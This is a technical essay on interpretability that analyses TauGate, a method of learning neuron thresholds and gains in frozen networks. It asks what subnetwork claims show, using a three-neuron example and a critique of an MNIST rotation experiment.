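# Thresholded neuron gates in frozen networks, and whether they reveal interpretable subnetworks

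## What a neuron gate is and what a subnetwork claim says

Training a neural network means adjusting a large set of numbers, its weights and biases, until the network does some task well. An engineer can then freeze those numbers and learn a much smaller set of new ones, one or two per neuron, which switch the neuron on or off or turn its output up or down. The neurons that stay on form a subnetwork. *Dopamine* (Ghasemlou, 2026) presents a method of this kind, TauGate, partly as a way to see which of a frozen network's existing computations a new task reuses.

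Learning which neurons of a fixed network to keep on for a task may reveal how the network does the task, depending on what a subnetwork is supposed to show. Researchers have meant at least four different things by this. The differences are easy to see in a network small enough to work out by hand.

### A network with three hidden neurons

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The task is to tell whether they differ. Between the inputs and the output sit three "hidden" neurons, A, B and C, side by side in one layer (large networks stack many layers). Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights and adds its bias. The result is its pre-activation, z:

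- A: z = x₁ − x₂
- B: z = x₂ − x₁
- C: z = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5

The neuron then applies an activation function to z, here the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(z, 0), which leaves a positive z unchanged and turns anything else into zero. The output is a weighted sum of the three results, y = A + B + 0.2C, and is read as "different" when y is above 0.5.

| Inputs | A | B | C | y | Answer | y with A off | y with C off |
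|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | same | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.1 | different | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | different | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | same | 0.3 | 0 |

All four answers are right. With A off, y for the inputs (1, 0) drops from 1.1 to 0.1, so the network wrongly answers "same". With C off, three of the four outputs shift a little, but all four answers are still right.

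Switching a neuron off in this way is called ablation, which means replacing the neuron's output with a constant. The simplest constant is zero, and the other common choice is the neuron's average output over some set of inputs. The choice can change the result. A's average over the four inputs is 0.25. If A is fixed at that value, the network still fails on (1, 0), and it also fails on (1, 1) because y rises to 0.55 there. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) preferred averages because zero is an arbitrary value, later parts of a network may depend on a neuron's usual output as a hidden bias, and zero ablation gave them noisy results.

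### Fixed masks and threshold gates

Suppose we freeze the small network's twelve weights and biases and put a gate on each hidden neuron. A gate is a switch on the neuron's output.

A fixed mask is a list of on/off values that stays the same for every input. The mask (1, 1, 0) keeps neurons A and B and removes C. Masks can also apply to individual weights, as in research on lottery tickets, which are sparse subnetworks that train well on their own.

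A threshold gate instead lets a neuron's output through only when the pre-activation z exceeds a learned threshold τ, so whether the gate is open depends on the input. The neurons whose gates are open for a given input are the active set. The gate often comes with a gain, γ, which multiplies the neuron's output. Changing a gain can change the network's answer without turning any neuron on or off. For example, doubling C's output raises y on (1, 1) to 0.6, which makes that answer wrong.

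An ordinary ReLU is a threshold gate with τ fixed at 0. In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) described it as a competition between z and the fixed value 0, and pointed out that a ReLU network therefore runs different subnetworks for different inputs. In the example, the active set is A and C for (1, 0) but only C for (1, 1). Raising C's threshold to 1 removes it from the active set for (1, 0) but not for (1, 1).

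A threshold gate gives one subnetwork per input, so identifying "the subnetwork for the task" requires a further rule for combining them. In this example, keeping every neuron that opens on at least one input would keep all three, and keeping only neurons that open on every input would keep none. Keeping neurons that open on at least half of the inputs is worse than either. With thresholds at zero, C opens on three of the four inputs and A and B open on one each, so this rule keeps only C, the one neuron the task doesn't need.

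The two kinds of gate can also behave identically on a task but differ on other inputs. With its threshold at 2, C stays shut on all four task inputs, just as it does under the mask. But on the inputs (2, 2), its pre-activation is 3.5, so the gate opens and the network outputs 0.7, classifying two equal numbers as different. Under the mask, the output is 0.

### Four claims and what would test them

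Someone who points at a subnetwork may be claiming any of the following, in rising order of ambition.

1. **Activity.** These neurons were active while the network did the task.
2. **Sufficiency.** These neurons do the task by themselves.
3. **Necessity.** The network fails at the task without them.
4. **Mechanism.** These neurons are how the full network does the task, in a form that a person can read.

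Testing for activity only requires recording which gates open. Such records can hold a lot of information. Srivastava and colleagues trained a ReLU network on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, and kept only the on/off pattern of its last hidden layer, discarding how strongly each neuron fired. They then classified each test image by finding the training images with the most similar patterns. On 10,000 test images, this method made 158 errors, compared with 161 for the network's own output. The active sets clearly correlate with the digit, but C shows how little such a correlation can mean for an individual neuron. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) note in their survey, *Toward Transparent AI*, that establishing a causal link between a neuron and what the network does requires an intervention such as ablation.

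For sufficiency, the experimenter keeps the subnetwork, ablates everything else and measures performance. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a score that puts the result on a common scale:

score(S) = (m(S) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance, S is the subnetwork running alone, M is the full network and ∅ is the network with every neuron ablated. A score of 1 means the subnetwork does as well as the full network. In the small network, with accuracy as the measure and zero as the constant, the full network gets four answers right. The fully ablated network always answers "same" and gets two right. A and B together score 1, A alone scores 0.5, and C alone scores 0.

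Many papers call this quantity "faithfulness". Wang and colleagues, for instance, use the term in their study of how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The subnetwork they found reached 87% of the full model's performance. But matching the network's performance is a much weaker property than working the way the network does. "Sufficient" is a safer term for the first property, and it leaves "faithful" for the second.

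A claim of sufficiency also needs to state the task and the tolerance. *ApproxBrain* (2026) makes this explicit by treating sufficiency as a property of a family of subsets rather than of one minimal circuit. It tests a published circuit of 148 neurons in a walking simulator. The circuit was sufficient at the published tolerance, and deleting any one or two of its neurons made it insufficient. Adding one more neuron brought the behaviour closer to the original, although the task did not require it, so a stricter tolerance could give a different circuit.

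To test whether a subnetwork is necessary, we ablate it and leave the rest of the network running. We use the same formula, with the remaining neurons in place of S, and the score should now be near 0. For A and B it is exactly 0, because C alone does no better than a network with every neuron ablated. Ablating any part of a network might hurt its performance, so a control is important. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) learned masks over the frozen weights of language models to find subnetworks that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the current one alone. Ablating such a subnetwork badly damaged the model's text prediction, while ablating a random one of the same size, spread over the layers in the same way, had almost no effect.

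Necessity ranks above sufficiency in the list only because people usually claim it in addition. Logically, neither implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain this with logic gates in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If a result needs both component P and component Q (an AND gate), each is necessary but not sufficient, whereas if either is enough (an OR gate), each is sufficient but not necessary. Adding exact copies of A and B to the small network makes it an OR case, because the original pair can still do the task alone but removing it no longer changes any answer. Real networks also contain spare components. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the components that normally copy the right name to the output, performance fell by only 5% because other components took over the copying.

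Arora and colleagues report near-perfect scores on both tests with about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, on the task of matching a verb to a singular or plural subject. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applies stricter statistical tests to six published circuits. These included tests of whether the circuit and the full model were equally likely to do better on a random example (equivalence), whether the model without the circuit kept any trace of the original performance, and whether the circuit contained unnecessary connections. Two circuits that people had built into a model by hand passed every test. Of the four discovered in trained models, none passed the equivalence test and two passed no tests. The discovered circuits were still far better than random subnetworks.

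### What the mechanism claim adds

A subnetwork that passes both ablation tests could still fail to explain how the computation works, or suggest the wrong explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two senses of "faithful" that are often conflated. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the model's at each layer.

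An account of the small network can give the right answer on all four inputs and still be false. One such account is that the network checks whether at least one input is 1 and cancels the result if both are. In fact, A and B take the difference of the inputs in each direction, and no neuron does the cancelling. Written as ReLUs, the false account is max(x₁ + x₂, 0) − 2·max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0). For the inputs (0.5, 0.5), this equals 1, which means "different", but the network's actual output is 0.1, which means "same".

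That suggests testing a mechanism claim by writing down the proposed steps, checking them against the values inside the network, and then using them to predict what the *full* network will do on inputs that weren't used to find the subnetwork. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) count an explanation as mechanistic only if it makes testable predictions. They also cite a case in which two teams had proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model, though both seemed valid.

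Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, carried out most of this programme. They trained small language models on Python code with most weights held at zero, learned a fixed mask for each of 20 simple tasks, and confirmed both sufficiency and necessity. They then interpreted three of the circuits by hand. One circuit determines how to close a list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. With this method, a longer list should dilute the average and cause mistakes, and the full, unmasked model did make them. This is good evidence, but the conditions were favourable. The team had trained the models to be readable, chose circuits that looked simple, and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each.

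Chang and Bergen found a subnetwork that closely matches a simple predictor but does not reach this level. They kept 0.17% of Pythia 1B's weights outside the embeddings (the tables that convert between tokens and vectors). The subnetwork's surprisal, a measure of how improbable each token is under its predictions, correlated at 0.96 with that of a simple table of word pairs, compared with 0.63 for the full model. The subnetwork thus does something that the full model does not visibly do, and Chang and Bergen decline to claim that the full model makes word-pair predictions as an intermediate step.

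None of the four claims requires the subnetwork to be the only one. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models and found that circuits with different connections were carrying out the same computation. The mechanism claim can also hold to a degree. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats faithfulness as graded, with the right measure depending on the use. In its example of safety, some kinds of input might need a perfectly faithful account, while a rough one would be enough for others.

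### What people want subnetworks for

An engineer can adapt a frozen model to a new task by training only its thresholds and gains and checking the accuracy, without making any of the four claims. This involves far fewer parameters than training the weights. A layer of 1,000 neurons that takes input from 1,000 others has a million weights but only 2,000 thresholds and gains.

Removing neurons to edit out a behaviour works only if the remaining neurons can't produce it, so the editor must also remove any backup neurons that could take over. The editor must then check that the network's other abilities survive.

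Auditing is the most demanding use. Räuker and colleagues point out that test sets can miss a model's flaws, and that those flaws sometimes even improve its score, which is a reason to search inside the network as well. Arora and colleagues hope to use circuits to find reasoning steps that a model does not state. An auditor with those aims needs to know about untested inputs, and a subnetwork's good performance on familiar inputs gives little assurance about them.

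## How a threshold gate works on one neuron

TauGate gives each hidden neuron of a frozen network two new numbers, a threshold τ and a gain γ, and trains only those. Ghasemlou defines the gated neuron in three steps:

1. The neuron computes its pre-activation z from its frozen weights and bias, exactly as before.
2. A gate turns z into a number between 0 and 1: g = σ(s(z − τ)).
3. The neuron passes on h = γ · ReLU(z) · g.

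Here σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at u = 0, so the gate is half open when z equals τ. The positive constant s, the sharpness, sets how abruptly the gate opens around that point. As z goes from half a unit below the threshold to half a unit above it, g rises from 0.38 to 0.62 with s = 1, and from 0.08 to 0.92 with s = 5.

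As s grows, the soft gate approaches a hard gate, 1[z > τ], which equals 1 when z exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. Ghasemlou trains the soft gate and suggests optionally hardening it afterwards so that a person can see which neurons fired. An optional sparsity penalty adds λ · mean(g) for each layer to the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce), averaging g over the layer's neurons and over the inputs. A larger λ penalizes open gates more heavily.

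### What a hard gate can change

On a ReLU neuron, a hard gate with a threshold τ of zero or below has no effect. If z is positive, it exceeds τ and the gate is open. If z is zero or negative, the ReLU already outputs zero, so the gate doesn't matter. The output is γ · ReLU(z) in both cases, so only the gain γ has any effect.

A positive threshold changes the function so that values of z between 0 and τ give zero, while values above τ pass at full size. Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019) introduced this function in *JumpReLU* as a modification to trained image classifiers. They chose one threshold by hand for the whole network and left the weights unchanged. On MNIST, a threshold of 1.0 lowered accuracy from 99.55% to 99.53%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, a threshold of only 0.07 lowered a larger network's accuracy from 94.31% to 92.58%. Removing weak positive signals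 evidently harms some frozen networks more than others, though pre-activations in different networks aren't on a common scale.

The same function later became common in sparse autoencoders, which are small auxiliary networks that represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives it, in the notation used here, as 1[z > τ] · ReLU(z), which is TauGate's hard gate with γ = 1. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions along with its thresholds, whereas TauGate uses the network's existing neurons.

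A hard gate can therefore turn a neuron off but can't turn on one that was already off. Ghasemlou describes adaptation as a shift of thresholds that makes different subsets of the existing features active. In the first hidden layer, the gates don't affect z, so each of these subsets is contained in the set that was active in the plain ReLU network. In deeper layers, gating can also turn on neurons that were previously off, because changing the first layer's outputs changes the pre-activations in the second.

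### The comparison with a bias shift

A simpler way to make a neuron harder to activate is to lower its bias by τ, which gives ReLU(z − τ). Ghasemlou notes that a threshold used this way acts much like a learned bias. The table compares the gate with the lowered bias for τ = 1 and γ = 1.

| z | ReLU(z) | Hard gate | Bias shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
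| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Both versions fire for the same values of z, but when the neuron is on, the hard gate's output is larger by τ. ReLU(z − τ) therefore already contains a hard on/off decision at the same threshold, and anyone can record it. This weakens one of the arguments for TauGate, since Ghasemlou presents a gate that can be hardened as something pure bias shifts lack, and as a direct way to control which neurons take part. Unlike the gate, a bias shift can also turn on a neuron whose pre-activation is negative. With τ = −1, it becomes ReLU(z + 1), which outputs 0.5 when z = −0.5.

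A threshold gate has an advantage over a bias-shifted ReLU when the size of the output matters. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is present half the time. When it is absent, z is noise centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, z is centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A plain ReLU with its cut-off at 0 gets the sizes right but fires on half of the noise. Using a bias to move the cut-off to 1 reduces this to about 16%, but a typical signal of 2 then comes out as 1. Doubling the output corrects that value but distorts others, so 1.5 becomes 1 and 2.5 becomes 3. The problem is that the bias sets both the cut-off and the amount subtracted from the signal. A threshold gate with its cut-off at 1 removes the same noise without subtracting anything, so 2 comes out as 2.

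A bias shift could matter a good deal in a frozen network, since later layers were trained on outputs of a certain size and can't readjust. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) used such a shift in the language model Llama, choosing ReLU(z − 1) to zero out about 95% of pre-activations. The model was about as accurate as with an ordinary ReLU, but they fine-tuned its weights after the change, and the gap between the two versions was wider early in that training than later.

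### A soft gate changes the network before any training

A hard gate that starts with τ = 0 and γ = 1 leaves a ReLU neuron's output unchanged. A soft gate with the same settings shrinks every positive output, and it removes a larger share of weaker signals. For s = 1 and z = 1, g is σ(1) = 0.73, so a neuron that used to output 1 now outputs 0.73. For z = 2, the output falls from 2 to 1.76.

Mirzadeh and colleagues write a family of activation functions as z · σ(βz). Setting β = 1 gives SiLU, β = 1.7 approximates GELU, and the function approaches ReLU as β grows. A soft TauGate neuron at τ = 0 follows the same curve for positive z, with s in place of β, and outputs zero for negative z. Inserting the gates therefore amounts to replacing the activation function that the network's weights were trained with.

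Adjusting the gain during training can undo only part of this. Setting γ to 1.37 restores the output for z = 1 but raises the output for z = 2 to 2.41. A strongly negative threshold would work better. With τ = −5 and s = 1, the gate is 99.8% open at z = 1. Ghasemlou reports neither the sharpness nor the starting thresholds, so it is hard to tell how much the gates initially disturbed the MNIST network, or how much of the learned change in the gains compensated for that disturbance.

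Hardening a trained soft gate causes a similar jump in the other direction. At τ = 0 and s = 1, the output for z = 1 goes from 0.73γ to γ. At τ = 1, with s still 1, the output for z = 0.9 goes from 0.43γ to 0. The hardened network therefore differs somewhat from the trained one, so a subnetwork read from its hard gates needs its own accuracy test.

### What the gate adds to an ordinary ReLU network

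As the three-neuron example showed, a plain ReLU network already has an active set for every input. *Deep Gated Networks* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) and *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020) both study training in terms of these active sets.

These active sets can be small without any added threshold. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) examined a version of Google's language model T5 and found that on average about 3% of the neurons in the layers they studied were active for a given input, down from about 50% at the start of training. The sets can also be informative. When Srivastava and colleagues plotted the on/off patterns of their ordinary ReLU network in two dimensions, the trained network's patterns formed ten clusters, one per digit, while patterns from the same layer of an untrained network had no visible structure.

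So the right baseline for a TauGate network is the same frozen network with its ReLUs alone. Finding that the TauGate network's active sets are sparse, or that they differ between digits, would not show that the gates had revealed anything. The gate adds a movable cut-off, which can exclude weakly active neurons and can exclude different ones for different tasks. An ordinary frozen network has one active set for a given image, but two sets of learned thresholds can give two, and we may learn something about the tasks from the difference.

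The rule for combining active sets into one subnetwork for a *task* decided the outcome in the three-neuron example, and it matters just as much in large networks. In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) trained a small six-layer language model with 32,768 neurons in each measured layer. They counted the neurons that were active on one token, at least once in a 512-token sequence, and at least once in an 8,192-token batch.

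| Share of neurons active | One token (average) | Anywhere in 512 tokens | Anywhere in 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| Last layer | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% |

The last layer is slightly sparser than the first on a single token, but it uses seven times as many neurons over a batch. If the subnetwork were defined as every neuron that ever fires, the last layer would hardly have one. *Polar Sparsity* (2025) describes a similar pattern in the much larger OPT-66B, where the combined set of active neurons stays small in early layers but approaches the full layer in deeper ones as more texts are batched together.

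Requiring a minimum firing frequency can keep far fewer neurons than taking the union, which includes every neuron that fires at least once. In the first layer of T5, Li and colleagues found that about 93.5% of the 3,072 neurons fired on fewer than 10% of tokens, yet every neuron fired at least once over roughly 410,000 tokens. A union therefore keeps the whole layer, while a 10% minimum, which is an arbitrary cutoff, keeps about 200 neurons.

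Combined active sets still contain some information. In OPT-6.7B, about 97% of neurons are off for any one token. If each neuron fired independently on 3% of tokens, about 1% of neurons would remain unused after 150 tokens, but Mirzadeh and colleagues found that about half did. Related inputs evidently reuse the same neurons. This could happen because a text or task has its own subnetwork, or because some neurons are more active than others on all inputs, so a second task is needed for comparison.

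### Why sharp gates are hard to train

Gradient-based training adjusts a parameter according to how much the loss would change if the parameter moved slightly. For a gate parameter, this depends on how much the neuron's output h would change. The gain's case is simple, because h is proportional to γ:

∂h/∂γ = ReLU(z) · g

The threshold acts only through g. The slope of the logistic function is g(1 − g), and raising τ by one unit lowers s(z − τ) by s, so the chain rule gives

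∂h/∂τ = −sγ · ReLU(z) · g(1 − g)

The minus sign means that, with a positive gain, a higher threshold lowers the output. The important factor, g(1 − g), peaks at 0.25 when the gate is half open and falls towards zero as the gate approaches fully open or fully closed.

For a neuron with z = 2, τ = 0 and γ = 1, the gate value at s = 5 is 0.99995. The gradient is 2.0 for the gain and −0.00045 for the threshold, a ratio of about 4,400 in magnitude. At s = 1, the gate value is 0.88, the gradients are 1.76 and −0.21, and the ratio is only about 8. In general the ratio is (1 + e^(s(z − τ)))/(sγ), which grows exponentially as z rises above the threshold. With a simple optimiser that uses the same step size for both parameters, an input far above the threshold therefore changes the gain much more than the threshold.

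Sharp gates are easy to interpret because almost every gate value is close to 0 or 1, so calling a neuron "on" or "off" loses little information. They are hard to train for the same reason. Ghasemlou notes that very sharp gates can make gradients vanish and very smooth ones can be less interpretable. Lakshminarayanan and Singh distinguish "active" gates, whose value is above some cut-off, from "sensitive" gates, whose value would change noticeably if the parameters controlling them changed. With suitable cut-offs, no gate is in both groups. In TauGate, a gate value g above 0.9 gives a g(1 − g) below 0.09, little more than a third of its maximum of 0.25.

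The problem is less severe if the weights can also learn. Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained whole networks with soft gates on CIFAR-10, and test accuracy rose with gate sharpness, from 59% at the lowest setting to 72% at the highest, compared with 71% for ordinary ReLUs. The weights of an open neuron receive a useful gradient even when its gate is saturated. In a frozen network, only the gain and the threshold can learn, and when the gate is saturated, nearly all the learning happens in the gain.

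As s increases, the threshold's gradient comes from fewer inputs rather than simply disappearing. The factor g(1 − g) is at least a tenth of its maximum only when z is within about 3.6/s of τ. Suppose a neuron's pre-activations are spread evenly over a range of six units, with the threshold well inside it, and training uses batches of 256 inputs. At s = 5, about 62 inputs per batch fall within that distance. At s = 50, only about 6 do, and each has a much larger influence, so the gradient estimate varies a lot from batch to batch.

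In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) analyze the extreme case, a perfectly hard gate in a sparse autoencoder. For any single input, a tiny change in τ almost never flips the gate, so the gradient is zero. But the *average* loss over all inputs does change, because raising τ slightly closes the gate for the few inputs just above it. They estimate this effect by treating the gate as if it had a slope within a narrow window around the threshold, while keeping it hard when computing the output. A window that is too narrow gives noisy estimates, and one that is too wide gives biased ones. The method is still in use. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adopts the same gate and also rules out training the threshold by direct gradient descent.

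In their formula, the effect of moving τ on the autoencoder's reconstruction error is proportional to τ, because an input that just crosses the threshold loses an output of size τ. At τ = 0, no output is lost. A sharp TauGate neuron that starts at τ = 0 is in nearly the same position, because its gate responds to changes in τ only for inputs where ReLU(z) is almost zero. Averaged over inputs, the gradient of its output with respect to τ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/s. This might help explain why learned thresholds contributed so little to accuracy in Ghasemlou's MNIST experiment, but without the sharpness and starting values it remains a guess.

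### What a count of strongly active neurons measures

Ghasemlou summarises a trained TauGate network by the fraction of gate values above 0.9. The logistic function exceeds 0.9 when its input exceeds ln 9, or about 2.2, so

g > 0.9 means z > τ + 2.2/s

The cut-off is therefore 2.2 units above the threshold at s = 1, 0.44 at s = 5 and 0.04 at s = 50. Suppose a neuron with τ = 0 receives pre-activations of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 3 on five inputs. It counts as strongly active on one input at s = 1, three at s = 5 and all five at s = 50. An ordinary ReLU would also be on for all five. A low count can thus result from a small s and needn't mean that training has concentrated the task in a few neurons. To interpret the count after training, a reader needs to know s and the count before training.

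The count also doesn't measure the neuron's output. With τ = −1 and s = 5, a pre-activation of −0.5 gives a gate value of 0.92, so the neuron counts as strongly active although its ReLU outputs zero. A neuron whose gain has fallen to zero can count as strongly active on every input.

The sparsity penalty has the same weakness because it depends on g alone. Training can reduce the penalty by closing gates on neurons that were silent anyway. It can also lower a gate and raise the gain to compensate. For a given input, a half-open gate with a gain of 2 passes as much as a fully open gate with a gain of 1, at half the penalty. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a similar problem with a standard penalty for sparse autoencoders, where shrinking the features and enlarging the weights applied to them lowers the penalty without making any feature inactive. They penalise the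 number of active features instead, which fixes the problem but again requires the substitute gradient. The equivalent for TauGate would be to penalise the number of neurons whose hardened output is nonzero.

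## The MNIST rotation experiment

Ghasemlou tested TauGate in a single experiment on MNIST digits, both upright and rotated by 45°. The frozen network already classified both orientations, and the aim was to see whether learned thresholds and gains could shift it towards the rotated one. Ghasemlou calls each orientation a "mode" and the shift "mode specialization".

The network has 784 inputs, one per pixel, two hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons each, and ten outputs, one per digit. Ghasemlou trained all its weights and biases for two epochs (passes through the training data) on an even mix of upright and rotated digits. Ghasemlou then froze them and trained the thresholds and gains for one more epoch on rotated digits. Ghasemlou repeated this with three random seeds and measured accuracy on an upright and a rotated test set.

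The design favours TauGate. Ghasemlou expects thresholds to help when the frozen network already has useful features for the target, because gating can't create missing ones. A network trained on both orientations should have some features for each.

### Accuracy against four alternatives

All the methods start from the same frozen networks. The table gives the mean accuracy and the standard deviation over the three seeds.

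| Method | What it trains | Trained parameters | Upright | Rotated 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | 0 | 0.832 ± 0.017 | 0.833 ± 0.016 |
| BitFit | The biases | 266 | 0.851 ± 0.005 | 0.852 ± 0.009 |
| TauGate | A threshold and a gain per hidden neuron | 512 | 0.850 ± 0.006 | 0.850 ± 0.010 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | Two thin matrices per layer, whose product is added to the weights | 10,448 | 0.855 ± 0.006 | 0.864 ± 0.005 |
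| Full fine-tuning | All weights and biases | 118,282 | 0.783 ± 0.007 | 0.887 ± 0.005 |

Ghasemlou's BitFit baseline trains 266 parameters, one bias for each of the 256 hidden and 10 output neurons, so the output weights must have stayed frozen. *BitFit* (2021), which introduced bias-only tuning for language models, also trains the final classification layer. The LoRA (low-rank adaptation) baseline trains 10,448 parameters, which implies that it updates all three layers. The first layer uses 8 × (784 + 128) = 7,296 of these, compared with its 100,352 weights.

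TauGate raised accuracy on rotated digits from 0.833 to 0.850, which is about 170 more digits classified correctly if the test set has MNIST's usual 10,000 images. BitFit did as well with about half the parameters, since its lead of 0.002 is much smaller than the variation between seeds. LoRA beat TauGate by 0.014 on rotated digits, with about twenty times as many parameters.

Ghasemlou acknowledges that bias-only tuning is a surprisingly strong baseline. The ranking might differ in a large model, since *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) reports that BitFit, which tunes only biases, performs much worse than other parameter-efficient methods above a billion parameters. But in this experiment, accuracy gives no reason to prefer a threshold and a gain to a bias.

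### The gains did nearly all the work

Ghasemlou also trained the thresholds and the gains separately.

| Trained part | Parameters | Upright | Rotated 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds only | 256 | 0.833 ± 0.017 | 0.833 ± 0.015 |
| Gains only | 256 | 0.850 ± 0.005 | 0.849 ± 0.010 |
| Both | 512 | 0.850 ± 0.006 | 0.850 ± 0.010 |

Thresholds alone did not change the frozen network's accuracy on rotated digits. Adding thresholds to the gains raised this accuracy by 0.001, or about ten images in 10,000. Ghasemlou says that gains account for most of the improvement and that thresholds alone provide little benefit. Weak gradients may have kept the thresholds close to their starting values.

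The thresholds-only result also helps show how much the soft gates disturbed the frozen network, which the method's description leaves open. With the gates in place and no gains to compensate, accuracy ended within 0.001 of the original, so either the disturbance was small or the thresholds learned just enough to undo it. In the second case, the thresholds would only have repaired damage that the gates had caused.

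Ghasemlou concludes that the thresholds mainly give the gates their meaning and provide a way to control which neurons take part. This could make thresholds worth having even if they don't improve accuracy. If training raised the thresholds of 100 neurons until they never fired, and accuracy stayed the same, we would know that the network could do without those neurons. To show this, though, an experimenter would have to report which gates closed and compare them with the neurons that the ReLUs had already silenced.

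The learned gains might be just as revealing, because a gain near zero removes a neuron for every input. Such a gain acts as a fixed mask, so there is no need to combine active sets from different inputs. Ghasemlou doesn't report the values of the gains or thresholds, so we can't tell whether adaptation switched any neurons off or only made many small adjustments.

### Upright digits improved as much as rotated ones

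If the gates had specialised the network for rotated digits, accuracy should have risen more on rotated digits than on upright ones. The table shows the change in each accuracy from the frozen network.

| Method | Upright | Rotated 45° |
|---|---|---|
| BitFit | +0.019 | +0.019 |
| TauGate | +0.018 | +0.017 |
| LoRA | +0.023 | +0.031 |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.049 | +0.054 |

TauGate trained only on rotated digits during adaptation, yet its accuracy improved at least as much on upright digits as on rotated ones. Only full fine-tuning ended with a clear difference in accuracy between the two orientations, scoring 10.4 percentage points higher on rotated digits. LoRA scored 0.9 points higher on rotated digits, and TauGate showed no difference.

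Ghasemlou counts the preserved upright accuracy as an advantage over full fine-tuning, and it is one for an engineer who needs both orientations. But it is poor evidence that the network switched modes. A simpler explanation is that the network had not finished training when it was frozen, and another epoch of almost any kind of training would have improved accuracy on both orientations.

An accuracy of 83% is very low for MNIST. A simple linear classifier, which has no hidden neurons, classifies about 88% of upright digits correctly. The TensorFlow beginners' tutorial trains a smaller network, with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, that reaches 97.8% on the test images after five epochs. Its accuracy on the training images is 95.5% during the second epoch. The tutorial's task is easier because all the digits are upright. Its network is also trained with a different optimiser and many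 more updates, 1,875 per epoch.

With Ghasemlou's batches of 256 images, one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images takes 235 updates. Two epochs of pretraining therefore take about 470 updates, or about 940 if the mix contained every image in both orientations, compared with 9,375 for the tutorial's network.

The variation between seeds also suggests that the frozen networks had not finished training. On upright digits, the standard deviation fell from 0.017 in the frozen networks to 0.006 after TauGate and 0.005 after BitFit. Since both methods started from the same frozen networks, the weaker networks tended to improve more. We would expect this if adaptation mostly made up for missed training, although three seeds are too few to establish a pattern.

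A simple control would be to train the thresholds and gains for an epoch on the original mix, or on upright digits alone. If rotated accuracy rose by the same 0.017, choosing rotated digits for adaptation would have made no difference. Ghasemlou trained TauGate networks on upright digits to compare their gates with those of the rotated versions, but doesn't give the upright-trained networks' accuracy. Starting from a fully trained network would also help, though at about 97% accuracy, any method would have less room to improve.

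Even with equal accuracy on the two orientations, the network could still be specialised internally, because the gates might open for different neurons in each. Ghasemlou reports two measurements of the gates that could reveal this.

### The share of strongly open gates

After adaptation, 28% of gate values were above 0.9, averaged over the two hidden layers and a batch of training images. Ghasemlou takes this as a sign that specialisation "concentrates activity into a minority of strongly active units". The paper doesn't report the percentage before adaptation, so it doesn't show that activity became more concentrated.

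The gates could easily have produced the same figure before any training. Suppose a layer's pre-activations z are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every threshold is 0. With s = 3.8, a gate value exceeds 0.9 when z is above 0.58, which happens 28% of the time. With s = 5, it would happen 33% of the time.

ReLU networks without added gates activate a similar share of their neurons on MNIST. Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 600 neurons. For a typical image, the share of active neurons fell from 50% at the start of training to 25% at the end. When they replaced a tenth of the labels with random ones during training, the share ended at 6%. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, penalised large activations in networks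 with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, and on average about 17% of the neurons were active on MNIST.

These shares aren't directly comparable with TauGate's 28%. They count every neuron with a positive output, whereas a gate value above 0.9 requires z to exceed the threshold by 2.2/s. The networks also differ in width, and Li and colleagues found that the share of active neurons on MNIST fell as they widened a two-layer network. Cornacchia and colleagues also used a loss function that they say produces sparser activity than the usual one. Still, 28% is unremarkable for a network that recognizes digits.

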